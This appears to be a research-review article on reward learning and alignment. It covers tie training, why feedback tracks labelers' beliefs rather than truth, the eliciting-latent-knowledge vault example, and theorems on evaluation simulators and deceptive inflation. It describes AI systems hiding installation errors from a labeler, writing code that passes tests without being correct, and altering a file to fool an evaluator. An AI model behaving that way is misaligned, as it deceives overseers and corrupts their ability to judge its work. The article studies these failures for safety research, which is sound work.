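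The researchers also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels based on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the street number, did not affect which hotel was better, but in the training data they correlated with the hotels' true value at 0.99. After training on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the correlation held, 74 percent when the researchers removed it, and 64 percent when they reversed it. The model had learned something about price and distance, since it still beat chance when the correlation was reversed, but it had also learned to use the irrelevant details.

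### Training on ties

To remove the spurious weight, Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses and choose the winner of each pair at random. This method, which they call tie training, needs no change to the loss.

If a model gives one response in such a pair a margin of m over the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

When two responses have the same quality and the label is equally likely to favor either one, the average logistic loss is 0.69 at a margin of m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2. A confident score adds more loss when the label disagrees with it than it removes when the label agrees, so training shrinks the margin. Because the responses have equal quality, any margin comes from spurious features, and the model can reduce it only by reducing the weights on those features.

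In the equation for the optimum, ties add nothing to μ, because the random labels make their average difference zero. They add only to the spurious part of Σ. If a share α of the training data consists of ordinary pairs, the weights settle where

[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ̃ = (2α/β) μ.

If a quarter of the data in the fourth row of the table are ties whose lengths differ as much as those of ordinary pairs, the length weight falls from 0.13 to 0.09. If the ties' average squared difference in length is five times as large, the length weight falls to 0.04 and the quality weight rises from 0.33 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 that a model with no access to length would learn. The general proof that ties shrink spurious weights also assumes that the ties do not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage, so it does not cover some badly chosen sets of ties.

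In the neural-network test, making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25 to about 70 percent with 32,000 pairs. Ties made little difference in small training sets because estimation error was large. In the hotel task, ties made up 30 percent of the training set.

| Training data for the hotel task | Correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
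|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties whose spurious details differ little | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties whose spurious details differ greatly | 92% | 83% | 87% |

All three rows used 5,000 ordinary pairs, so the hotel task does not test the effect of volume. It does show that the content of the added pairs matters, since the last two rows used equal numbers of ties. In further runs, making 10 percent of the training pairs ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11 points, about half the gain from making 50 percent of them ties.

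Trainers who add pairs in which the shorter answer wins have to know that length is a problem, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did. If they add too many, the model may learn to prefer short answers. Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, avoids both problems. If a feature differs between the two responses and has some weight in the model's score, it creates a margin between their scores, and training shrinks that weight even if nobody has thought of the feature. The loss on ties is lowest when the margin is zero, so training stops shrinking the weight once the scores are equal. To make a tie, a trainer could ask a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then have raters check that the two versions are equally good.

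Ties affect only the features that differ within a pair, though, and an unnoticed feature may be the same in every pair. In all these experiments, the researchers built their ties by varying features they already knew to be spurious. The mathematics implies that ties also help with features nobody has identified, but the researchers have not tested this on natural preference data.

### Choosing which ties to use

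A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate the push from a single tie. If d is the difference in spurious features between its two responses and m is the margin, the gradient of the loss is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) d,

which is zero when m is zero and grows with the size of the margin. Their simplest method trains a model on ordinary pairs, uses it to score a large pool of ties, and selects those with the largest margins. A more expensive method also estimates how the other weights would readjust. Under the assumption that the differences d follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data, they prove that ranking by margin is the best rule, to a first approximation, for anyone who sees only the margins.

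They tested the selection on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a revised hotel task, in which ordinary training gave 30.5 percent accuracy when the correlations were reversed. Adding 500 ties with large margins from a pool of 2,000 raised this to 92.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 ties chosen at random. In another task, the model had to prefer the safe answer to a question, which usually contained more copies of a blue diamond emoji. Accuracy under reversal was 68.4 percent with selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones. Selection saves training time, but its advantage over random choice narrows as the number of ties selected approaches the size of the pool.

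Qwen3-4B, which has about four times as many parameters, was no less vulnerable. It scored 12.7 percent on the reversed hotel task without ties, 62.6 percent with 500 ties selected by margin, and 27.2 percent with 500 ties drawn at random. These figures come from a single run.

On the hotel task, ties worked better when a new model trained on them together with ordinary pairs than when they were added to the training of a model that had already learned from the ordinary pairs. With all 2,000 ties and the spurious details made uninformative, the new model was right 95.8 percent of the time and the continued model 86.9 percent. For hotels that differed only in the spurious details, the average squared difference in score was 0.48 for the new model and 32.75 for the continued one, up from 27.38 before any ties. The continued model had become more accurate but still responded to the lobby.

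### Who decides that two answers are equally good

Tie training requires someone who can tell when two responses are equally good. Suppose labelers make their ordinary comparisons quickly, and how good a response looks at a glance has a correlation of 0.8 with how good it is. Careful review raises the correlation to 0.95, but a quick reviewer usually misses the flaws that a careful one misses. Pairs that look equally good on careful review can still look different at a glance, so training on them as ties reduces the weight the model gives to first impressions. When a reader put this case to Elliott Thornley, a co-author of both papers on ties, he agreed that the method would do this but no more. If trainers can judge equality only by how responses look on careful review, ties cannot teach the model to distinguish that appearance from actual quality.

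This follows from the equation for the optimum. When two responses look equally good on careful review, they do not differ in careful appearance, so such ties add nothing to that feature's entries in Σ and do not directly affect its weight. The responses may still differ in real goodness, in ways the reviewer missed. If the model gave real goodness its own weight, random labels on these pairs would shrink that weight, as they do the weight on length.

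## How the feedback process ties belief to truth and approval to goodness

Reviewers can only label what they believe, which limits tie training and every other method that learns from the judgment of people or AI systems.

### From the world to the label

A label comes at the end of a chain:

state of the world → evidence the labeler sees → labeler's belief → label

Suppose a model states that a bridge opened in 1932, which is true. A rater looks the bridge up in an encyclopedia that misprints the year as 1923, believes it, and marks the answer wrong. The real year influenced the label only through the printed entry and the rater's belief. If the bridge had really opened in 1923, a rater with the same belief would have given the same answer the same label. In symbols,

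P(label | answer, belief, truth) = P(label | answer, belief).

Once the answer being rated and the rater's belief are known, the truth does not help predict the label. So the best prediction of the labels from the raters' beliefs is, on average, at least as good as the best prediction from the truth, for any set of questions, however large. Labels can also depend on other things, such as a taste for long answers, but these do not give the truth another way to affect the label.

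Mistakes can enter at different links. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same readings, which don't include sunshine. They can reward a correct answer about the wind, but on sunshine they can only reward an answer that matches their own guess. More sensors would help here. In another example, a drone streams camera pictures and laser distance measurements to an operator who cannot interpret the laser data. The AI may judge the distance to an object much better than the operator, even though both have the same evidence, so more sensors would not help.

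### Counting the misses

Suppose trainers collect 100,000 labels, and 3 percent are predictably wrong because the labelers share popular misconceptions. The table compares a model that gives true answers with one that gives the answers the labelers believe, assuming each has all the information it needs to do so.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Misses when aiming at truth | Misses when aiming at the labeler's belief |
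|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% systematic | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% systematic | 30,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 3% random flips | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% random flips | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% systematic, 2% random flips | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Any number | none | 0 | 0 |

When the labels contain systematic errors, the elimination arithmetic that ruled out accidental candidates counts against the intended concept. "True answers" disagrees with 3 percent of the labels, so e is 0.03, and the chance that it fits 1,000 labels is 0.97^1000, or about 6 in 100 trillion. "Answers the labeler believes" has an e of zero, so it fits every label.

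A learner that allows for some noise will not rule out the truth over a few contradictions, but the labelers' beliefs will still fit the labels better. A model that predicts the truth can do no better than to give each label a 97 percent probability of being right. Its average logistic loss is then 0.135 per label, while a model that predicts the labelers' beliefs can bring its loss close to zero. This difference would soon outweigh even a strong initial preference for the truth. If a learner that follows Bayes's rule starts out a million times more confident in "true answers" than in "answers the labeler believes", about 100 labels, three of them wrong, make it equally confident in both. Neural network training does not follow Bayes's rule exactly, so its inductive bias may matter more or less than this calculation suggests.

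Random flips leave the two concepts level at any volume, because nothing about a case tells the learner whether its label flipped.

The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes trainers who reward a model for answering that nothing happens when someone breaks a mirror, and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model might learn to give the same reply when asked about sticking a fork in an electrical socket, and one example about sockets would correct that. But if the trainers mark a single false answer as right, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, while "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. This holds for a learner that must fit every example. In ordinary training, a single mistaken label has little effect and is not enough to show whether the mistake follows a pattern.

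### Yudkowsky's item 20

In item 20 of his 2022 list of dangers, on the MIRI website, Yudkowsky argues that raters' mistakes are systematic, calling them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from feedback therefore learns an unfaithful description of what people prefer, because the best explanation of people's answers also predicts their mistakes. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimizer. On this view, a better learning algorithm would not help, since it would only find the pattern in the mistakes sooner. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised whatever the operators' ratings refer to would kill the operators.

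The claim about the best explanation follows from the first two rows of the table, assuming only that the errors are predictable. The claim is stronger if the errors are also compactly describable. If each mistake were a separate oddity, a model would have to memorise them one by one, which wouldn't help it on new questions. Learning a misconception that covers thousands of questions helps immediately. The conclusion about killing the operators assumes perfect learning and perfect maximisation, and no real system achieves either.

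### Why tolerance of random noise is no answer

Neural networks can learn well from data in which most labels are wrong, which might suggest that flawed human ratings reduce quality only slightly. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They trained networks to read handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for every correct one, and their best network still read 91 percent of new digits correctly. On a harder set of small photographs, a network exceeded 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

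With 100 random labels for each correct one, each digit gets about ten random labels, and the right digit gets one more. For an image of a 4, the label "4" therefore has a probability of 11/101, and every other digit has 10/101. The best guess is still 4, and with enough data the network learns to predict it. More noise requires more data. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

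Rolnick and colleagues also tried more structured noise, in which wrong labels favoured digits that networks often confuse with the right one. Performance hardly suffered until the most common wrong digit was nearly as likely as the correct one. In all these experiments, though, a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but not on the particular image. Similarly, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves its result only for errors spread evenly across the wrong classes, and leaves errors that depend on the class or the individual example to future work.

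Misconceptions cause errors in particular kinds of cases. Suppose labelers read every 4 with a closed top as a 9, and such 4s make up 3 percent of the images. The labels are 97 percent accurate, compared with about 11 percent in the experiment with 100 random labels. But the most likely label for a closed-top 4 is "9" however many images there are, so a network that learns the labels well will read it as a 9. Figures for the whole class would not reveal the problem, because if 4s are a tenth of the images, 70 percent of them still have the right label.

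Three percent is a small loss on questions like those in training, but the loss may differ when a system searches for answers that earn high ratings.

### The diamond in the vault

If trainers remove every wrong label, a model that outputs the truth and a model that outputs the labeler's belief will both match all the labels, even with ten times as many. Perfect labels therefore remove the pressure towards the labeler's belief without creating any pressure towards the truth.

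Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge around this tie. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that its owners cannot understand. A part of the AI called the predictor uses a camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

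The predictor must somehow represent such a swap to predict the footage that follows it. The owners could therefore attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on episodes in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can be confident about what happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do perfectly in this training. They assume the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables, in which the observed facts determine how likely everything else is. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The direct translator, an honest reporter, finds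 the points where the predictor places the diamond and converts them into the person's terms. The human simulator, an evaluation simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and sets the person's variables as someone who saw them would.

If a clumsy thief carries the diamond off in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is still there. Episodes with a perfect fake would distinguish the two reporters, but the trainers left them out because they could not label them reliably. If one slipped in, the fooled labeler would mark the simulator's answer as correct and the honest reporter's as wrong.

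To get better-informed labels, a trusted person could run the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose, and label the episode from their own knowledge of the trick. These labels would count against a model that simulates the fooled observer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a model could instead simulate a very thorough person, who checks the footage and actions for every trick a human operator might think of. Its answers would match the operator's labels and would be wrong only on tricks beyond human understanding. The labels would still be tied to a person's beliefs, so better information would reduce the number of cases where belief and truth differ without separating the two concepts. Their report looks for the worst case and rejects a method if it fails in any plausible situation, so the argument does not establish how often training would produce a simulator.

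### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues turned the vault argument into theorems. In their model, an evaluator forms a best guess about the correct answer from what it can observe. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.

The first theorem concerns mistakes that the agent can predict. An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, under some training condition and for some question,

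the y that maximises P(evaluator's verdict = y | what the agent sees) ≠ the y that maximises P(truth = y | what the agent sees).

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is robustly capable in training is an evaluation simulator. Reward depends only on matching the evaluator's verdict, so an agent maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess about that verdict. A capable agent in this model also knows what is probably true, so on questions where the evaluator makes these mistakes, it gives an answer it does not believe.

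Suppose the engineer in the paper's code example overlooks a certain timing fault in 60 percent of the programs that have it. When the agent recognises the fault, the program is most likely faulty, but the engineer's most likely verdict is "correct". Answering "correct" earns the reward 60 percent of the time and the honest answer earns it 40 percent of the time, so the agent can learn the mistake. If the engineer overlooked the fault only 40 percent of the time, the honest answer would earn more reward, even though the engineer's errors still followed a pattern. As with the handwritten digits, the result depends on which label is most likely in each kind of case. A reward model that predicts how often raters prefer an answer would still capture the 40 percent error rate. Occasional misclicks are never learnable in this sense, because the most likely verdict is still the true one.

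The theorem covers a single decision with a single reward, where the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. It holds for almost all such environments. It also requires exactly optimal behaviour in training, which real models do not achieve. The theorem classes such an agent as an evaluation simulator, but the proof shows only that the agent copies the evaluator's mistakes where they occur in training. An agent that copied the engineer on timing faults and was honest about everything else could also be optimal in training.

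The second theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some condition outside it. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof relies on the ambiguity defined earlier, in which an agent that pursues "match the evaluator" is as capable in training as one that pursues "give the true answer".

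The second theorem establishes a possibility but gives no probability for it. It relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, and whether real training is indifferent depends on its inductive bias.

If evaluators could always recognise truth, developers could reward honesty by rewarding truth, even without seeing what an AI believes. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee does best by calling what they think most likely, so the reward encourages honesty even when the honest call is wrong.

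### Approval and goodness

For an AI that acts in the world, the chain has the same form:

what the AI does and what follows from it → what the labeler sees of this → how good the labeler thinks it is → approval

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 simulation in which people watched video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it. Their approval followed from what they believed about the hand, so training reinforced the wrong behaviour.

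A second camera could have shown whether the hand held the ball. Many other factual mistakes are found later, when someone checks an atlas or waits to see whether a forecast comes true. There may be no such check for goodness. If labelers reconsider an outcome and change their minds, their new verdict is still one of approval or disapproval, made with more evidence or after longer reflection. Some philosophers define the good as what a fully informed and reflective person would approve of. That definition brings goodness closer to approval, but the labels still record what actual labelers approve of with the evidence they have.

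Approval can go wrong in two ways. A labeler may approve a plan to close a clinic because they do not know that its patients have nowhere else to go, or because they know this but care too little about it. Better evidence can correct the first mistake, but correcting the second takes someone else's judgment about what matters, and a model can learn to predict that judgment too.

Yudkowsky adds two difficulties in the same list. A powerful system would act in a world that nobody fully understands, so people could not tell by inspecting a proposed action whether its consequences would be good. An AI can also get a high rating by deceiving, corrupting or replacing its raters. If it replaces them, the ratings no longer match "outcomes people approve of", only "whatever produces a high rating". Developers cannot safely let such cases happen in training, so the feedback will not contain them.

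### Passing tests and correct code

Developers often replace the human judge of a program with automatic tests, and then the chain contains no human belief at the moment of labelling:

how the program behaves on every input → how it behaves on the inputs the tests try → pass or fail → reward

When a model is rewarded for code that passes tests, the rewards can fit "passes the tests" as well as they fit "is correct". A function that takes one 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a suite of 50 tests tries at most 50 of them. A program that is right on those and wrong on all the others passes. If the programs that pass in training are exactly the correct ones, the rewards fit both concepts equally well. Once the model writes a wrong program that passes, the rewards fit "passes the tests" better. The same happens if a test expects the wrong output, because every correct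 program then fails.

Tests have an advantage over approval because developers can write more of them later, and some faults show up when people use the program. But the model may be able to change the evidence. Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which a language model altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist.

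### Feedback from a partial view

For a labeler who sees everything, there is a theorem that favours rich data. Let G(s) be how good a whole episode s is by the labeler's standards. Suppose the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model, and so prefers s to another episode s′ with probability

σ(β [G(s) − G(s′)]),

where β now measures how consistent the labeler is. With unlimited comparisons, the frequency of each choice reveals its probability, and each probability reveals the difference in G. The comparisons therefore determine G up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from this result and ask what happens when the labeler sees only part of each episode.

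In their model, the labeler sees observations o and judges by the average of G over the episodes that might have produced them:

G_obs(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where B(s | o) is how probable the labeler thinks episode s is after seeing o. If trainers use the standard algorithm, which assumes a full view, they recover G_obs in place of G. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each episode always produces the same observations, the best policy under the learned reward is the one whose episodes look best to the labeler. This holds with unlimited comparison data.

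Their main example is an agent that installs software while the labeler sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5, and no attempt 0. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5. When the log is empty, the labeler thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried. The empty log therefore looks worth −5p, and installing with errors suppressed looks worth

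(6 − 5p) / 2,

which is more than 1 whenever p is below 0.8. Even a labeler who thinks a hidden failure as likely as no attempt will reward the agent for hiding errors. In the researchers' own simulations of this task, the agent switched from hiding errors to open installation exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the truly best policy partly because the labeler overestimates it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in full to the supervisor, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the standard method produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the labeler,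 the trained policy must show at least one of the two failures. The same argument applies to direct preference optimization.

The problem disappears in the unrealistic case where the labeler knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, because the agent's average score is then accurate. If the agent always suppresses errors, such a labeler treats an empty log as a certain failure and values the strategy at 0.5, which is its true value.

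### When the reward is recoverable

Trainers could get more from the same feedback if they knew what the labeler believed in each case. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much more. If B is the table of the labeler's beliefs, two versions of G produce identical choices whenever they differ by some D for which

B · D = 0,

apart from an added constant. If no reward function can produce such a D except zero, the feedback determines G. Otherwise several versions remain, and no amount of feedback can choose between them.

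In the installation task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the labeler sees that log and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent suppressed them. If we add 90 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtract 10 from the value of success without suppression, the expected value the labeler assigns to the log stays the same, since 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The altered values fit every comparison perfectly, and an agent trained on them would suppress errors.

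Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a result that data on an expert's behaviour, however rich, determine the reward only up to a term that depends on a value assigned to each state. Changing this term doesn't change the best policy. Ambiguity from a partial view, however, can change which policy is best.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small cases with a simulated labeler. Standard training never found the truly best action, while training that accounted for the labeler's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory allowed several answers, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

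People do not assign a probability to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. A labeler thinks a program has each feature to some degree, and the rating is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by how much the labeler values that feature. In a simplified version of their coding example, the labeler gives a valid program 3 points, adds 1 if it is simple, and subtracts 5 if it has a security vulnerability.

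| Program | Features it has | Features the labeler believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid | valid | 3 |
| B | valid, simple | valid, simple | 4 |
| C | valid, vulnerable | valid | 3 |
| D | valid, vulnerable | valid, vulnerable | −2 |

Trainers who have ratings for A, B and C and assume that the labeler noticed everything will conclude that a vulnerability carries no penalty. If they know instead that the labeler missed the vulnerability in C, they will conclude that the ratings give no information about vulnerabilities, so any value fits, even a reward. Once program D is also rated, trainers who know what the labeler noticed can work out that the penalty is 5. They can then correct the rating of C from 3 to −2, although the labeler never noticed its vulnerability.

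Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine how good every episode is if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the labeler believed in. The labeler may be wrong about many programs, as long as the beliefs cover enough combinations of features and the trainers know those beliefs. If the trainers do not know the beliefs, adding D helps much less. With equal numbers of programs like C and D, a simple model that treats all vulnerabilities alike would learn a penalty of 2.5. If missed vulnerabilities were nine times as common as noticed ones, it would learn 0.5, and more programs in the same proportions would not change that. A model that could predict which vulnerabilities the labeler notices would fit all four ratings exactly by penalising only those.

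So the method needs information that the feedback does not contain, though that knowledge may not have to be exact. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of beliefs is sufficient if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, but further comparisons will not remove that error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related case, in which beliefs about what happened come from an inexact model of the environment, which distorts the features behind each comparison.

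All of these results treat the labeler's values as the standard. They can correct for a labeler who did not know that the clinic's patients had nowhere else to go, but not for one who knew and did not care. Lang and Forré note that one can always write down a model whose only feature is goodness itself, with the labeler's belief being how much goodness they think is present. To use that model, trainers would already have to know how good each outcome is.

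## Which of two tied concepts training favours

If every label fits "true answers" and "answers the labeler believes" equally well, the training method's inductive bias determines which one a model aims at, and adding more labels of the same kind does not change this. If some labels contain systematic errors, the labels favour "answers the labeler believes", and inductive bias then affects how soon and how completely training moves the model towards that concept.

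### Reproducing a label or recognising the thing itself

Paul Christiano's 2015 Arbital essay *Unsupervised learning and AI control* contrasts the two outcomes, using the example of a system that learns to recognise which scenes contain humans. He expected that if developers trained it to reproduce people's labels, more sophisticated versions would converge on those labels. Many AI researchers hoped that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, might instead give the system a concept of a human that let it judge which scenes "really" contain one, even where a person would make a mistake.

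Christiano thought this hope reasonable but was not convinced that it was much more likely than not to come true. He advised safety researchers not to rely on it until they understood unsupervised learning better. He thought the contrast mattered more for messier concepts such as "good". It was fairly clear that a system trained on labels would keep getting better at predicting what a labeler would say, but it was not clear what the other kind of system would do.

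His essay also mentions a hybrid, in which unsupervised learning builds a system's representations and supervised training then uses them to produce useful behaviour. Developers now make language models in roughly this way, and feedback links the model's behaviour to one of the concepts it learned in pretraining, or to some mixture of them.

### What the proposed biases predict

Researchers have suggested several biases that might determine which of the two concepts a model learns. Under a *simplicity* bias, training finds concepts with short descriptions first. Under a bias towards *concepts already present*, the model uses something it learned in pretraining before it builds anything new. *Early learning* matters because once one concept fits most labels, little error remains to drive learning of the other, an effect called gradient starvation. A *speed* bias favours computations with fewer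 steps, since a network has a limited number of layers.

| Bias | Favours "true" if | Favours "what the labeler believes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | the model's internal information translates easily into human terms | a description of the labeler is shorter than that translation |
| Concepts already present | truth is the more prominent concept in the situation | people's opinions are more prominent |
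| Early learning | training connects answers to truth first, and the labels contain no systematic errors | training connects answers to belief first, or systematic errors remain to be fitted |
| Speed | the model has to work out the truth anyway | the truth takes many steps to work out and a person's guess takes few |

The earlier calculation for a learner that follows Bayes's rule also applies to simplicity. In the standard idealisation, a concept whose description is b bits longer starts out 2^b times less likely, so the million-to-one preference in that example is a handicap of about 20 bits. If 3 percent of labels are systematically wrong, as before, even a handicap of 10,000 bits would disappear after about 51,000 labels, a third of the number of preference pairs used for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model. If the labels contain no errors, the handicap never disappears, and simplicity alone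 determines which concept the learner favours.

Nobody knows which of the two concepts is simpler for a large model. In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, an honest reporter must convert the predictor's points in space into a statement about a diamond. If a more capable predictor represents the world in ways further from human ideas, that conversion gets longer, while a description of the human viewer stays the same length.

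Learning the true answers early only partly protects a model from wrong labels. Suppose a model has already learned to favour the true answer by a margin of 4 on every question. In the loss described earlier, each correct label then pushes the weights with a strength of 1 − σ(4), or 0.018, and each wrong label with a strength of 0.982. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, they supply 63 percent of the total push. Much of their effect cancels if the errors are random, because they push in no consistent direction, but systematic errors all push towards whatever feature they share.

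A preference for faster computation can favour either concept. In the vault example, the predictor already has to track a stolen diamond to predict the camera footage, so an honest reporter only needs to read off the result, while a simulator must also work out what a viewer would think. In code review, however, finding a subtle fault in a long program may take far more steps than predicting that a hurried reviewer will approve it.

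### The diamond proposal

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) gives the most detailed story in which training favours the intended concept. It is a thought experiment about whether trainers could instil one chosen value, a desire for diamonds. It is not about safety, and in the story the AI goes on to kill everyone. The trainers begin with a large pretrained model that already has a concept of a diamond, and teach it to move around by imitating people. They then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place, which rules out unintended rules such as "go to shiny objects".

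Turner argues that each reward strengthens whatever computation led the model to act. Since the model already represents "there is a diamond nearby", the smallest useful change connects that concept to approaching the diamond. Once the connection earns reward reliably, gradient starvation keeps stranger concepts from replacing it. The model also acquires a weak desire for human approval, which Turner expects to stay weak because few of the model's rewards depend on approval.

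John Wentworth replied that assuming the labelers make no mistakes was fatal to the argument. Once the model has any internal representation of how people assign the labels, that representation will match the label in cases where the concept "diamond" does not. The reverse will happen rarely and only by chance, so training will reinforce the representation of the labeling process more.

Quintin Pope disagreed. He argued that human brains also learn from a reward signal, but people, even neuroscientists, do not usually end up pursuing the activity of their reward circuitry. People learned that the circuitry exists by reading about it, not by inferring it from the rewards they received. In Pope's view, inferring a distant cause behind one's observations is very hard for any neural learning process, and networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning a more complex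 rule that explains them. When learners do guess at a hidden cause, they usually guess wrong, as religions did when they attributed natural disasters to an angry god.

Turner added that the model in his story learned about diamonds in pretraining but never encountered this labelling process. It would be odd for updates early in training to build a concept of the labellers and connect it to behaviour when the model already had a suitable concept.

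Wentworth answered that the model needs to represent only a simple pattern in the errors, not the whole labelling process, and that human errors usually have such a pattern. He also disputed that "diamond" was as ready to use as Turner thought, because "produce diamonds" and "approach diamonds" each combine several concepts. He argued that the comparison should therefore be between the length of such a combination and the length of a rule that covers some of the errors.

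The bit-counting idealisation shows why the difference between a whole process and a simple pattern matters. For a learner that assigns each label a 3 percent chance of being wrong, encoding a wrong label takes about five more bits than encoding a right one. A 50-bit rule describing a single misconception would therefore make up for its length after ten wrong labels that follow it.

### How much a few errors matter

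Turner asked for concrete examples of errors. If the trainer rewarded the model 99 percent of the time for cut gems but only 90 percent of the time for uncut ones, he expected it to steer somewhat more strongly towards cut gems, with no disaster. Wentworth agreed that withholding a deserved reward is mostly harmless, but argued that rewarding something bad, such as a convincing fake, is dangerous. "Things that look like diamonds" is about as natural a concept as "diamonds", since people use both for the same jewellery, and every rewarded fake would strengthen the first concept at the expense of the second. Trainers can add correctly labelled fakes to the training data, but only fakes they can recognise.

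Turner was not convinced, because the fakes would be a small part of long training in which the model also played games and solved mazes to reach diamonds, and few of those tasks would involve appearances. Pope expected training to produce many overlapping concepts of a diamond, each with some influence, so that labelers' bias towards jewellery would make the model favour polished stones.

This stemmed from a disagreement between Wentworth and Turner about how a concept's influence grows. Wentworth expected it to grow exponentially with the number of bits the concept predicts correctly. Under the 3 percent idealisation, ten wrong labels would multiply the odds of the concept that predicts them by about 10^15. Turner thought influence might grow roughly in proportion to the share of errors, in which case ten errors among thousands of labels would hardly matter. Wentworth later said that his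 case did not depend on exponential growth, because long training on varied data or a winner-takes-all contest between concepts would be enough. The two also disagreed about whether an AI with slightly wrong values would seek out the cases where those values fail, which is a separate question from which values it acquires.

Another commenter pointed out that if the model came to value diamonds before it understood how its training worked, it might avoid the actions that would make it care about labels instead. Wentworth thought a model would pick up patterns in the labels long before it could steer its training this way.

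Both sides argued mostly from analogy, and the diamond example favours Turner in a way that does not carry over to language models, because his robot has never encountered its labelers. A language model has read millions of statements by people who share the labelers' misconceptions, and the experiment with Anna's cup found that models represent a person's belief as well as the fact. A missing concept is therefore unlikely to be what keeps such a model from aiming at the labeler's belief.

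### Whether the simplest concept is the wrong one

One argument for pessimism is that so many functions fit any set of training data that training will probably not find the intended one. Zack M. Davis, who also thinks that advanced AI is very dangerous, objected to this in a discussion of an essay that compared the possible results of training to countless strange shapes that pass the same test. Training is not equally likely to find every function that fits. Many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, and small changes to those settings do little damage, so training tends to find simple functions. Davis concluded that a pessimist has to show that the simplest fitting function is the wrong one, as Yudkowsky's item 20 asserts.

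One respondent answered that a preference for simple functions is no reason to expect safe ones, since nobody knows which simple function would fit the data of future training runs. Davis agreed that this was a real danger but saw it as a failure to choose good data, not as training producing something unrelated to its data. Davis argued that people can get a fair idea of what a model will learn by looking at its training data, and that if the data reward the wrong thing, the model will learn the wrong thing.

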